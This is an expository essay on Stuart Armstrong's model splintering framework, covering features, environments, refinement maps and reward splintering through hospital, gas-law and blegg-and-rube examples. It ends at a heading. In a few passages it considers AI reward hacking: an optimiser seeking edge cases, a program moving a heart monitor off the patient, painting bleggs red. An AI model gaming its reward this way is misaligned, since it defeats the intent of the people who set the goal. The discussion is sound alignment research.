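# Model splintering as refinement between feature-based world models: the formal framework

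## How the framework describes a model, a refinement and a reward

Model splintering is Stuart Armstrong's name for what happens when an agent, human or artificial, moves from one imperfect model of the world to a richer one, and a goal that was clear in the old model has several possible meanings in the new one. Suppose a hospital program has the goal of keeping patients alive, and its model records each patient only as "alive" or "dead". The program then gets a better model, which tracks heartbeat and brain activity separately. In most patients the two go together, so the old goal still applies. But a ventilator can sustain a patient whose heart still beats and whose brain has stopped functioning. The old goal doesn't specify what to do for that patient, because the old model could not describe the case, and more medical data will not settle it.

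The problem is general because people state nearly all their goals in terms of some model. Armstrong's later essay *Value generalisation theory of change* gives the examples of making money and saving lives, where money and lives are objects in the agent's model that may not correspond neatly to anything in the underlying physics. Agents with different purposes also divide the same surroundings differently. A geologist has many terms for rocks, while a doctor out walking may need only "in my way" and "not in my way".

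### Where the framework comes from

Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published the framework in August 2020 as a long post full of examples and a shorter technical companion that set out the definitions. In February 2021 he largely replaced the companion with a version in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. His five-post sequence *Generalised models* begins with the long post, followed by the category theory version, and omits the companion. The basic ideas are still easiest to see in the two 2020 posts, though these differ in a few important details.

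Armstrong's starting complaint was that theorists had neglected the simple question of how the model an agent has today relates to the one it will have tomorrow. Much of the theory of intelligent agents begins with a perfect reasoner and treats practical systems as approximations to it. The usual example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computer program that could be generating its observations. Researchers then ask how closely a real model approximates the ideal, and how the ideal changes with new evidence.

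The question needs separate treatment because AIXI has no step that detects when a goal may have lost its meaning. When its observations stop fitting classical physics and start fitting quantum mechanics, AIXI moves probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. An agent that examined the change of model directly could notice the problem, then act cautiously or ask a person. It could also recognize whether asking would be enough. One doctor's answer about the ventilated patient is enough if every doctor agrees, but not if the doctors themselves are unsure.

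Armstrong also had two more modest reasons. First, nobody has a complete morality that a programmer could implement, so there is no ideal to approximate. People start with partial rules of thumb and extend them as new cases come up. Second, a partial extension is often enough for the task. For example, a sorting robot doesn't need a theory of odd objects if its human colleagues remove them beforehand.

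One can object that a Bayesian program could learn about brain activity through ordinary updating if its hypotheses included brain activity from the start. Armstrong granted that such a reconstruction is always available in hindsight, but replied that the program's difficulty was that it lacked the feature, and a reconstruction that begins with the feature assumes this difficulty is already solved. The reply is sound, but the approach it defends applies only once a richer model exists, and offers no way to tell in advance which feature the present model lacks.

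Such a theory needs a single notation for models as different as Newtonian mechanics, a causal graph and a medieval lord's picture of feudal duty. Turing machines and set theory can already encode anything, but Armstrong set further requirements in his lecture slides *"Generalised" models*. The notation should encode models easily and describe transitions between them in a way people can follow.

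### Features, worlds and environments

A generalised model is a triple M = (F, E, Q), where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments the model covers, and Q is a probability distribution over those environments.

A feature is a label with a set of possible values. The possible values of "temperature" are the positive numbers, and those of "temperature at a place and time" are combinations of a place, a time and a positive number. Armstrong allowed a feature to take one value, several or none, because features in ordinary scientific use routinely lack a single value. White light, for example, has many frequencies at once and no height.

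The labels have no meaning of their own in the formalism. Temperature and the frequency of light both range over the positive numbers, so their sets of possible values are identical, and Q distinguishes them. If Q relates a quantity to pressure, volume and amount of substance as the gas laws relate temperature to them, that quantity plays the role of temperature, whatever its label.

A world is any choice of which feature values hold and which do not, whether or not the combination makes sense. If the features have n possible values in total, there are 2ⁿ worlds. For example, an object with two features, colour (red or blue) and texture (smooth or furred), has four possible values and so 2⁴ = 16 worlds, including some in which it is both red and blue and some in which it has no colour. If each feature must take exactly one value, 4 worlds remain. If the only objects that occur are red and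 smooth or blue and furred, 2 remain.

E is the set of environments, which are the worlds that the model covers. The choice of E can express a rule about features, such as which ones take a single value and which may take several, or a limit on where the model holds. For example, Newtonian mechanics has all the features it needs to describe a ball moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light, but its predictions for that ball are wrong, so a world containing the ball is left out of E. Because this limit is part of the model, a physicist can extend the theory past it without calling the old version false.

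The record is also useful for goals. Suppose someone has met only red smooth objects and blue furred ones, and asks for "the red ones". They have made no decision about red furred objects, and the absence of those objects from E records this.

The long post tries to avoid using worlds, because nobody has access to the underlying reality and a list of possible realities may not help anyone understand a model. The companion uses them freely, but the two disagree less than they seem to, because a world in the companion is only a combination of the model's own feature values. Two real situations that differ only in ways no feature captures therefore count as the same world.

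### Probabilities, complete and partial

In the simplest case Q gives a probability to every environment. For two sets of environments E₁ and E₂, the conditional probability of the first given the second is the standard one:

Q(E₁ | E₂) = Q(E₁ ∩ E₂) / Q(E₂), provided that Q(E₂) > 0.

Forecasting tomorrow's weather from today's, inferring something about the past, and calculating a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount all have this form, in which some known facts constrain others. Armstrong used it to describe these different models in one notation. He added that Q should be simple to express in terms of F, since that is what the features are for.

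A Bayesian model, which consists of a set of possible worlds and a prior probability P over them, is a special case. To express it in the framework, we choose enough features to tell any two worlds apart, let E be the whole set of worlds, and set Q equal to P. If no feature could separate two worlds, we can merge them and add their priors, because no observation would change their relative probability. The long post mistakenly includes an extra factor of P(E₁) in the conditional formula for this case, printing it as P(E₁ ∩ E₂)P(E₁)/P(E₂). If E₁ and E₂ are the same event, with probability one half, the printed formula gives that event a probability of one half given itself, when the answer should be 1.

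Many scientific models don't give a full probability distribution. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, and any three of them fix the fourth. But the volume alone gives no information about the pressure without a prior over temperatures and amounts, which the law doesn't include. For models of this kind, the companion redefines E as the collection of pairs (E₁, E₂) for which Q(E₁ | E₂) exists, and keeps the probabilities consistent with axioms like those Karl Popper gave for conditional probability in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Armstrong still had a question mark beside "partial, un-normalised" in his slides. A full distribution over E is enough for the basic definitions.

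### Refinement

The coarse model, M = (F, E, Q), is the model before the change, and the refined model, M∗ = (F∗, E∗, Q∗), is the richer one after it. Their environments consist of values of different features, so comparing them requires a refinement map, q, which takes a refined environment to the coarse environment it is a version of.

The map need not apply everywhere. The refined environments on which q has a value are the matched environments, written E∗₀, and they are the ones that count as versions of old cases. The map must, however, reach every environment in E, so that the new model covers everything the old one did. All the refined environments that q sends to one coarse environment e form the fibre of e:

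q⁻¹(e) = {e∗ in E∗₀ : q(e∗) = e}.

The hospital example uses invented figures for a ward of 100 patients. The coarse model has one feature, status, and two environments, "alive" and "dead". The refined model has three features: heartbeat, brain activity and wakefulness. Wakefulness is undefined for a patient without brain activity.

| Refined environment | Patients in 100 | Value of q |
|---|---|---|
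| Heartbeat, brain activity, awake | 54 | alive |
| Heartbeat, brain activity, asleep | 27 | alive |
| No heartbeat, no brain activity | 9 | dead |
| Heartbeat on a ventilator, no brain activity | 10 | none |

The fibre of "alive" has two members, the awake patient and the sleeping one, and the fibre of "dead" has one. The ventilated patient is an environment of the refined model but lies outside E∗₀.

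To judge whether the new model is an improvement, Armstrong translated its probabilities back into the old vocabulary. The distribution that Q∗ induces on E is

Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)).

In the ward, the induced probability of "alive" is 81/90, or 0.9. The calculation excludes the ten ventilated patients because it conditions on the matched environments. M∗ then counts as a refinement of M if Q∗₀ is "at least as good as" Q (Q∗₀ ⪰ Q). If the coarse model also gives 0.9, the two models are equally good on the old cases, so M∗ counts as a refinement.

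Armstrong never defined ⪰. He described it as some mix of accuracy and simplicity, so two people who weigh these differently can disagree about whether M∗ refines M at all. In his slides, he separated refinement from improvement. Refinement means only that each coarse environment corresponds to one or more finer ones, while improvement keeps the features and environments and replaces Q with something better. He remarked that most model changes are refinements followed by improvements, and he listed the poor fit of improvements and features among the weaknesses of the category version. The lack of a definition for ⪰ matters little when studying what happens to a goal, because whether the goal keeps its meaning depends mainly on the new features, the new environments and the map q, and hardly at all on how much better the new predictions are.

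The choice of q matters much more, and the definitions also leave it to whoever applies them. Suppose the hospital's old records had marked ventilated patients "alive". Then q could reasonably send them to "alive", the fibre of "alive" would grow to three members, and the puzzle about the goal would not arise. When an AI system has learned a task from a fixed set of training cases, q is fairly easy to choose. The matched environments are those that fit the training cases, and q drops the added features. But when the coarse model is a human vocabulary, there may be no record of which cases it covered.

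A refinement can add features, extend the model to new surroundings, or only sharpen Q. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the host asked whether the theory was about new discoveries in physics or about arriving somewhere slightly different from home. Armstrong placed both on one continuum, with changes of ontology (the basic kinds of thing a model contains) at the far end.

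Some readers doubted that landing outside the training data counts as refinement. Suppose a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by colour. It fails on a white cat, but its features and probabilities haven't changed, so it has refined nothing. These readers see refinement as something a system does, unlike landing outside the training data, which happens to it, and they think an engineer would guard against the two in different ways. The notation can still describe the case if F stays the same, E∗ contains E plus the white cats, and q leaves the old cases unchanged. But the refined model then belongs to the engineer, who knows that the surroundings have changed. A classifier that keeps no record of its own E can't notice the change. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the definitions, but it is a reason to doubt that they are enough for a system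 to detect such changes.

The line between F and Q also depends partly on how one describes the system. Most neural networks never formally change their features, since all their learning goes into adjustable parameters. One can describe almost any system with a fixed F by assigning every change to Q.

### Rewards and the ways they splinter

A reward function R gives a number to every environment of the coarse model. In the ward, R(alive) = 1 and R(dead) = 0. A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ on the refined model that agrees with R on every matched environment:

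R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀.

This condition should apply only to e∗ in E∗₀, as in the long post. The companion states it for every e∗ in E∗, but q is undefined for the ventilated patient, so the right-hand side is undefined too. Extending q to all of E∗ would not help, because the equation would then determine R∗ completely, so every reward would have exactly one refactoring and nothing could splinter.

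A refactoring is constant on each fibre, so the awake patient and the sleeping one must both receive 1. It can assign any reward outside the matched environments, so "reward a heartbeat" and "reward brain activity" are both refactorings of R. They agree on 90 patients and disagree on the 10 on ventilators. The average reward across the ward is 0.91 under the heartbeat rule and 0.81 under the brain rule. "Reward brain activity, and give 1,000 for every ventilated patient" is also a refactoring, which is why Armstrong needed a narrower notion.

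He called the acceptable ones natural refactorings. The definition can be reconstructed from his discussion of it as three requirements:

- R∗ ≈ R∘q on E∗₀, where R∘q means "apply q, then R". Near agreement with the old reward on the old cases is enough.
- R∗ has a simple definition in terms of the refined features F∗ and the old reward R.
- The features in F∗ are themselves simple to define.

The last requirement stops anyone from making a contrived rule look simple by hiding its complexity in a contrived feature. Simplicity still depends on the choice of features. Armstrong noted that it makes a large difference whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures". A reward for keeping things at standard temperatures takes one term with the second feature and more with the first. He suggested that "simply" might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length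 of the shortest program that computes the rule, but did not commit to that definition.

Reward splintering occurs when a reward R has natural refactorings R∗₁ and R∗₂ that disagree on E∗ by more than an accepted margin, written R∗₁ ≉ R∗₂. M∗ is then said to splinter R. The companion's definition, that no unique natural refactoring exists, also covers the case where there is none. Some refactoring always exists, since one can copy R∘q on the matched environments and assign any values elsewhere, but there may be no simple one. An agent with two candidates has to choose between them or hedge, while an agent with none has no brief way to state its goal.

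Armstrong acknowledged that these definitions contain loose terms, and proposed replacing the yes-or-no signs ≈ and ≉ with a measure of the degree of splintering. Whether a reward counts as splintered can then depend on which measure is used. The heartbeat rule and the brain rule differ by 0.1 on average over the ward, but by 1 in the worst case. With an accepted margin of 0.2, the reward is intact by the average and splintered by the worst case. The average may be enough for an observer who only sorts patients, but it is a poor guide for an agent with power over what happens, because such an agent can make rare environments common. *Value generalisation theory of change* argues that an optimising AI will seek out unusual edge cases of its goal, where the nominal score and the intended result diverge.

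A reward can still splinter when it is written only in terms of features that every later model will keep, such as raw sensor readings and motor commands. A reward on the output of a heart monitor extends in an obvious way to any refined model, but it extends the wrong goal, since the program can now succeed by attaching the monitor to something other than the patient. If the refined model has separate features for the signal and the heart, and the original goal was learned from cases in which the two always agreed, then "reward the signal" and "reward the heart" are both natural refactorings of that goal, so the reward splinters.

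Armstrong defined feature splintering in terms of reward splintering. For a feature f in F and a set S of its values, let R_{f,S} be the reward that gives 1 when the value of f lies in S and 0 otherwise. M∗ splinters the feature f if it splinters R_{f,S} for some S, and it splinters the model M if it splinters at least one of M's features. In the ward example, the reward for "status is alive" is R itself, so the refined model splinters the reward, the status feature and the coarse model.

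The companion also describes feature splintering as the lack of a single natural projection from all of E∗ back to E that extends q. A projection can send the ventilated patient to "alive" or to "dead", and applying R after each projection gives the heartbeat rule and the brain rule. This description is close to the first but not equivalent. A reward that gives the ventilated patient 0.5, halfway between the two rules, is a good refactoring, but no projection produces it because R never takes the value 0.5.

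*Reward splintering for AI design*, a later post, reduces the triple to a pair, M = (F, Q). The AI creates and updates its own features, and people assign only one of them, the reward R. Reward splintering is then one instance of feature splintering, whereas in 2020 the definition of feature splintering depended on reward splintering. A drawback of the shorter notation is that, without E, the record of which cases the goal was meant for has to come from Q.

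One broken feature is enough to splinter a model, so a particular goal can survive the splintering. If the program's task had been to report free beds, for example, the distinction between heartbeat and brain activity would not have mattered. The early posts used the same name whether or not the goal survived. A later post by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman distinguishes model splintering, in which features and concepts break down in the move to a new world model, from value splintering (or reward splintering), in which the goal breaks down.

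A split between features is value-relevant when the inherited reward no longer determines how to value the newly distinguished cases. For the goal of keeping patients alive, the split between heartbeat and brain activity is value-relevant, but the split between awake and asleep is not, and few people would want it to be. However, the formalism excludes the second split by stipulation, because an exact refactoring must treat all members of a fibre alike. It would also exclude a distinction that the person who set the goal would care about a great deal once shown it.

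## Gas laws: one coarse state that covers several gases

Armstrong's first illustration of a refinement is a gas. Unlike the hospital ward example, which used invented figures, this one has measured constants and a well-known law connecting its features.

The coarse model has four features: pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount of substance n. Its Q is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where R is the gas constant. One mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) at 300 K, or 27 °C, in 24.94 litres has a pressure of 1.000 bar, roughly that of the atmosphere. If we squeeze it into 1 litre at the same temperature, the law gives 24.9 bar. These answers are the same for every gas.

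Real gases deviate from the law because their molecules take up room and attract one another. As OpenStax's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior* explains, the van der Waals equation adds a correction for each effect:

(P + n²a/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

The constant a corresponds to the strength of the attraction between molecules and b to their size. For one mole, the equation becomes P = RT/(V − b) − a/V². For one mole of carbon dioxide in 1 litre, the molecules' volume raises the pressure from 24.9 to 26.1 bar, and their attraction then lowers it by 3.7 bar, to 22.4 bar. Helium atoms hardly attract each other, so the effect of their volume is larger than that of their attraction, and the pressure is above the ideal value.

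The pressures below use the constants in Mombourquette's *Table of selected van der Waals Parameters* (2020), converted to litres and bars. For the gases that OpenStax also covers, its slightly different constants change the one-litre pressures by at most 0.03 bar.

| One mole at 300 K | a (L² bar/mol²) | b (L/mol) | Bar in 24.94 L | Bar in 1 L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gas, ideal law | – | – | 1.000 | 24.9 |
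| Helium | 0.035 | 0.0238 | 1.001 | 25.5 |
| Nitrogen | 1.37 | 0.0387 | 0.999 | 24.6 |
| Oxygen | 1.38 | 0.0319 | 0.999 | 24.4 |
| Methane | 2.30 | 0.0430 | 0.998 | 23.8 |
| Carbon dioxide | 3.66 | 0.0429 | 0.996 | 22.4 |

Armstrong's refined model adds only one feature to the original four: the volume occupied by a mole of the molecules themselves, which corresponds to b. Adding b isn't enough to determine the pressure. Carbon dioxide and methane have almost the same b, but their one-litre pressures differ by 1.4 bar because their values of a differ. The refined model therefore needs both a and b as features, or a feature for the identity of the gas.

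### The fibre and the limits of the old model

Suppose the coarse model records pressure to the nearest hundredth of a bar. At 24.94 litres, the recorded pressure is then 1.00 bar for all five gases. The refinement map q rounds the pressure and drops a and b, so it sends all five refined environments to the same coarse environment (1.00 bar, 24.94 litres, 300 K, one mole), and they belong to its fibre.

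Armstrong's version of q drops the molar volume but doesn't round. The example doesn't quite work with exact pressures, because although the fibre of the state at exactly 1.000 bar would still contain carbon dioxide at that pressure, the van der Waals equation gives that combination probability zero. Which cases in the fibre are likely therefore depends on how precisely the coarse model records pressure. A gauge accurate to a thousandth of a bar would separate carbon dioxide from nitrogen.

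In a 1-litre cylinder, the gases' pressures differ by whole bars, and the ideal law is noticeably wrong for some of them. Armstrong therefore limited E to standard conditions of temperature and pressure, where the law holds well. The one-litre cylinders are then environments of the refined model that lie outside E∗₀, like the ventilated patient, so the coarse model does not cover them.

A pressure limit alone would define the boundary of E only crudely. In a worked example from OpenStax, 3.46 moles of carbon dioxide in 4.25 litres at 229 °C have a pressure of 33.5 atmospheres by the ideal law and 32.4 by the van der Waals equation. The two results differ by about 3%, compared with 11% for the one-litre cylinder at 27 °C, even though the cylinder is at a lower pressure. Attraction between molecules matters less in the hot gas because they move faster.

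The boundary also depends on the type of gas, which the coarse model has no feature for. At 300 K in 1 litre, the ideal gas law is within 1% of the true pressure for nitrogen but more than 10% off for carbon dioxide. The coarse model cannot include the nitrogen cylinder in E and exclude the carbon dioxide cylinder, so whoever sets its limits must exclude both or accept the error for carbon dioxide.

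### Translating the new predictions back

To calculate the induced distribution Q∗₀, we need to know how common each gas is. Suppose a store has ten containers, five of carbon dioxide and five of helium, each holding one mole at 300 K in 24.94 litres. If the gauge reads to the nearest hundredth of a bar, both models predict a reading of 1.00 bar with certainty, so they are equally good.

Now let the gauge read thousandths, and let E include any reading within half a percent of the ideal law. The ideal law predicts 1.000 with certainty. The refined model, translated back into the four old features, gives

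Q∗₀(P = 0.996 | V, T, n) = 0.5 and Q∗₀(P = 1.001 | V, T, n) = 0.5.

This step averages probabilities, not pressures. The mean pressure in the store is 0.9985 bar, but no container has that pressure. The old features don't specify which gas a container holds, so expressing the refined model's information in those features turns it into uncertainty about the reading.

Measurements can show whether Q∗₀ is "at least as good as" Q. For one mole of a real gas, PV = RT(1 + B/V + …), where B, the second virial coefficient, depends on the gas and the temperature. The fits in LibreTexts' *Second Virial Coefficients* give B at 300 K as about −122 cm³ per mole for carbon dioxide, −15 for oxygen and −5 for nitrogen. For helium, *Pressure-Volume-Temperature Relationships of Gases* (Levelt Sengers, Klein and Gallagher, 1971) lists 12.0 at 273 K and 11.3 at 373 K, so the value at 300 K is about 12.

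In the mixed store, these coefficients imply readings of 0.995 for carbon dioxide and 1.001 for helium. The van der Waals prediction is off by 0.001 for carbon dioxide and correct for helium, so it is clearly more accurate than the ideal law. But in a store that contains only nitrogen, the coefficients imply a reading of 1.000. The ideal law predicts this correctly, while the van der Waals equation predicts 0.999. The van der Waals equation fails the test for a refinement there because it is both more complicated and less accurate.

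The same thing happens at higher pressure. In 1 litre, the pressure of nitrogen calculated from the measured coefficient is about 24.8 bar, closer to the ideal value of 24.9 than to the van der Waals value of 24.6. For carbon dioxide it is about 22 bar, much closer to the van der Waals value of 22.4 than to the ideal one. Levelt Sengers and colleagues found that laboratories disagreed about nitrogen's B by up to 1.5 cm³ per mole, but this changes the one-litre pressure by only 0.04 bar, too little to reverse the result. Whether one model is judged to refine another can therefore depend on which cases are common.

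### Six ways to refine a model

Armstrong's 2020 companion post, *Technical model refinement formalism*, lists six types of refinement, each with an example. The table shows what each type does to the three parts of the model.

| Type | F | E | Q | Armstrong's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-improvement | Same | Same | Better | Using the sine of the angle, instead of the angle, for refraction |
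| Environment extension | Same | Larger | Same on old cases | Moving from training to wider testing |
| Natural extension | Same | Larger | Same simple rule, applied more widely | Taking Newtonian mechanics from the Earth to the solar system |
| Non-independent feature extension | Larger | Described with more features | Same on old cases, after averaging | Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics |
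| Independent feature extension | Larger | Described with more features | Same on old cases, whatever the new values | Adding mild rotation to planets that don't collide |
| Feature refinement | Larger | Described with more features | Better on old cases | Moving from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation |

The refraction example shows that Q can improve without any change to the rest of the model. Suppose light enters glass with a refractive index of 1.5. At 10° from the perpendicular, a rule that divides the angle by 1.5 gives 6.7°, and the correct rule, which divides the sine, gives 6.6°. At 60°, the two rules give 40° and 35°. Both rules use the same two angles as features and apply to the same rays.

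An environment extension only requires Q∗ to agree with Q on the old cases, so its predictions for the new ones could be anything. A natural extension also requires one simple rule to cover both the old and the new. Neither condition requires the new predictions to be true. Applying the ideal gas law unchanged to one-litre cylinders would be a natural extension, even though its result for carbon dioxide is more than 10% too high. The general definition of refinement does not require the new predictions to be true either, because it compares the two models only on the old environments.

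The two kinds of feature extension differ in what happens when someone learns the value of a new feature. In an independent extension,

Q(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | E∗₂) for every E∗₂ with q(E∗₂) = E₂.

In an independent extension, details about the new features don't change predictions about the old ones. For example, an astronomer who learns how fast a planet turns has no reason to revise its predicted orbit. In a non-independent extension, new details can change old predictions, provided the changes cancel on average over the old cases. For example, a physicist who learns that two balls carry electric charge will predict different paths for them.

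For feature refinement, the companion states only that F grows, which is also true of both feature extensions. The table's "better on old cases" comes from the companion's gas example, which adds features to improve predictions of pressure. That example also enlarges E, since the van der Waals model covers high-pressure cylinders that the old model left out, so all three parts of the triple change at once.

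These differences affect when a reward can splinter. In a Q-improvement or an independent feature extension, every refined environment is a version of an old one, so E∗₀ is the whole of E∗. A reward can then splinter only if its refactorings are allowed to differ slightly from the old reward.

### Paying for pressure and paying for gas

Suppose a program controls a compressor and receives one point for each bar of pressure in a tank. Both models have pressure as a feature, so the reward carries over directly, and a litre of carbon dioxide earns 22.4 points. The companion paper makes the same point about momentum, which gives a natural refactoring as long as momentum still makes sense in the new model. The program may now prefer helium, which earns 25.5 points, but only because it has learned more about how to get pressure. The reward is still for pressure.

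This depends on the reward being defined as pressure. If the program had inferred its reward function from rewards given near 1 bar, nRT/V would have fit them almost as well as pressure, and that function would give 24.9 points for the same litre of carbon dioxide.

Suppose a hospital program receives one point for each litre of gas at 1 bar that it delivers to a patient who needs oxygen. The coarse model predicts the pressures of oxygen and helium almost perfectly. The refined model's predictions for the two gases differ by only 0.002 bar, but pure helium would suffocate the patient.

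Nitrogen's attraction constant is almost the same as oxygen's, and even in 1 litre their pressures differ by only about 0.2 bar, yet pure nitrogen also suffocates the patient. Carbon dioxide and methane differ by 1.4 bar, and the patient can breathe neither. A difference between gases may therefore matter for predicting pressure but not for the goal, or the reverse. A program that added features only when they improved its pressure forecasts would learn to separate carbon dioxide from methane long before it separated oxygen from nitrogen.

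As in the ward, whether the reward splinters depends on q. If q sends oxygen and helium to the same coarse state, an exact refactoring gives both the same reward. But if the hospital had only ever received oxygen, so that q matches only oxygen to the old cases, then "reward any gas" and "reward only oxygen" both fit those cases but give helium different rewards. The coarse model contains the same four numbers in either situation, so it can't show which q is right, but the delivery records can.

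### Refinement and abstraction

Refinement is sometimes the exact reverse of abstraction. An abstraction leaves out information that is irrelevant to some purpose. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out the motion of the individual molecules, and going from the law back to the molecules would be a refinement.

In a footnote, Armstrong explained why this isn't always so. Someone who starts with a model of the neurons in a brain might abstract them into emotional states and drop the neurons. A refinement could add the same emotional states as new features while keeping the neurons. The new features are more abstract than the old ones, but the model still includes all the old detail. He thought splintering was closer to the opposite of abstraction, because it is a sign that the old abstract features are no longer sufficient.

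The van der Waals model refines the ideal gas law by adding two constants. It is also an abstraction, because it replaces a description of about 6 × 10²³ molecules with those two constants and four other numbers.

Armstrong suggested using refinements to add the features an agent needs and abstractions to remove those it doesn't, but left this for later work. The gas example suggests that removing features can be risky. An agent that judges relevance by how well it can predict pressure could merge oxygen and nitrogen into one average gas without harming its pressure predictions, but it would lose the distinction that the patient depends on.

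## Red cubes and blue eggs: when several extensions of a reward fit the old cases

Armstrong's next example has infinitely many candidate rewards, compared with two for the hospital's oxygen program, and it shows why his definition of splintering needs the word "natural". He took it from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Disguised Queries* (2008), which is about how people use categories.

In the essay, a new worker at a factory sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs also have fur, flex slightly and are opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and almost no rubes do. A senior sorter later mentions that bleggs contain nuggets of vanadium ore and rubes contain shreds of palladium, both useful in industry.

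As long as all these features go together, the worker doesn't need to know which of them makes an object a rube. The question comes up only for an object that has some features of each kind. One egg is purple but furred, flexible and opaque, so the senior sorter puts it in the blegg bin without hesitation. About 2% of bleggs look ordinary but contain palladium, and these are harder to classify. The worker would put them in the rube bin because of the metal, but anyone guessing whether they glow should treat them as bleggs. Yudkowsky concluded that "Is it a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions.

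Armstrong kept the objects and asked what happens to a reward for counting rubes when the model of them becomes richer.

### Many ways to count rubes

The coarse model M has two features, colour and texture. Under its Q, an object is red exactly when it is smooth, and blue exactly when it is furred. An environment is a batch of objects, and the reward R is the number of red ones.

The first refined model, M₁, adds shape and luminance. A program that uses M₁ could count the rubes in a batch by counting the red objects, the smooth objects, the cubes or the objects that stay dark. If the batch contains ten rubes and any number of bleggs, each method gives 10, so all four are refactorings of R.

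Any weighted mix of the four counts is also a refactoring if its weights sum to 1:

R∗ = αR_red + βR_smooth + γR_cube + δR_dark, where α + β + γ + δ = 1.

In a batch with r rubes, each count equals r, so the mix equals (α + β + γ + δ)r = r. If the weights didn't sum to 1, the mix would be wrong for every batch with at least one rube.

The weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's examples is

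R_cube + ½R_smooth + ½R_dark − R_red.

This rule subtracts a point for every red object, yet it counts rubes correctly in every old batch. Armstrong pointed out that the wrong sign causes no errors even when the program can detect only an object's colour. The program infers from Q₁ that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube, so it still gives the object 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 point.

That inference is only as reliable as Q₁. Suppose a fraction p of the red objects are rubes and the rest are red, furred, glowing eggs, which score −1 each. The average score of a red object is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p = 0.9 but negative when p < 0.5.

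Rules other than weighted sums can also be refactorings. For example, counting the objects that are both red and smooth fits the old batches, and so does counting the objects with at least three of the four rube features. A rule that scores objects one at a time has 2⁴ = 16 kinds of object to score, because there are four features with two values each. The old cases fix two of these scores, 1 for a rube and 0 for a blegg, and leave the other 14 free. Weighted sums cover only a small part of the possible scorings because they have just three free weights (the fourth follows from the others).

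Two programs can therefore classify every object the same way without sharing any features. One might use only colour and texture, and the other only shape and luminance. Armstrong suggested using this kind of match to check how people interpret a program. For example, engineers might believe that an image classifier recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They can confirm that this description and the classifier's category cover the same training images. If the two later give different results for a new image, the classifier can report that the engineers' interpretation has failed.

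The candidates also include rules about the program's own sensors. Armstrong considered a model with ten features, five for properties of the objects and five for the matching detector signals. If the signals were always correct in training, "count the objects that my detector labels red" is also a refactoring. This is the same problem as in the heart monitor example. Armstrong suggested that a program could identify the problem by detecting that its reward has splintered, and then ask for more information.

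### New features without splintering

The move from M to M₁ doesn't splinter R, because all the refactorings agree in every environment with nonzero probability. The environments of M₁ include blue cubes, about which the rules disagree, but Q₁ gives those environments probability zero.

This verdict assumes that Q₁ stays true whatever the program does. If the reward were the number of red objects, a program with red paint could increase it by turning a blegg into a red egg. *Reward splintering for AI design* treats correlations that an agent's own actions can break as another form of splintering, which may call for extra caution. By that standard, M₁ is adequate for a program that only picks up objects, but not for one that can also paint them.

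Armstrong's second refined model, M₂, divides colour into four values: red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue. Suppose eight of the ten rubes are red and two are reddish-purple. Counting only the objects whose new colour is "red" gives 8 instead of the old reward of 10, so this rule is not a refactoring, even though it uses the same word as the old reward. Counting both colours gives 10, because q sends both to the old value "red". If every rube has one of these two colours and every blegg has one of the other two, this count still matches the counts of smooth objects, cubes and dark objects. The reward still carries over to M₂, although its definition in terms of colour is longer.

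If an egg were exactly halfway between red and blue, like the purple one in Yudkowsky's factory, we would have to decide whether to class it as red. The other three counts would leave it out either way, so the counts would differ only if purple were classed as red.

### One furred cube

The third refined model, M₃, has the same features as M₂, but its environments also contain a red, furred, dark cube. The table compares this cube with two other possible additions to a batch of ten rubes. For simplicity, all ten rubes are plain red.

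| Rule | Ten rubes | With an ordinary rube added | With a red, furred, dark cube added | With a red, furred, dark egg added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count red | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Count smooth | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Count cubes | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Count dark | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Equal mix of the four | 10 | 11 | 10.75 | 10.5 |
| Cubes + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 10 | 11 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
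| At least three rube features | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Count red, except the added object | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The red, furred, dark egg comes from Armstrong's slides, which show it with a question mark between the two categories. In the slides it also contains vanadium, so it has two features of a rube and three of a blegg. Calling it a blegg on that basis assumes all five features have equal weight, but the old cases give no evidence about the weights.

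Under the exact definition, any nonzero probability of a single furred cube splinters the reward. Armstrong imagined environments that typically contain a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs. If one of these also contains a furred red cube, counting red objects gives 1,000,000,001 and counting smooth objects gives 1,000,000,000, a difference of one part in a billion. A yes-or-no definition treats this environment the same as one in which half the cubes are furred, so it is too strict to be useful.

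Allowing some disagreement solves this problem, as long as the margin is relative to the size of the reward. The two counts differ by one object in each batch, but one object is about 10% of the reward in the small batch and almost nothing in the large one.

A margin isn't enough by itself, because the weights in a mix can be as large as we like. If red objects have a weight of 1,000,000,001 and smooth objects have a weight of −1,000,000,000, the weights sum to 1, so an ordinary rube still scores 1. But the furred cube scores 1,000,000,001 and doubles the total for the whole batch. No reasonable margin would cover that difference, so we need some other reason to reject the rule.

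Armstrong proposed using disagreements between sensible rules to detect that a program has left its training conditions. These disagreements can involve features that nobody noticed in training. Suppose the program later learns to detect metal. If every rube in its training batches contained palladium and every blegg contained vanadium, "count the objects with palladium" becomes another refactoring. If many rubes elsewhere in the factory contain vanadium, this rule and "count red" give very different answers there.

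### Exceptions for a single object

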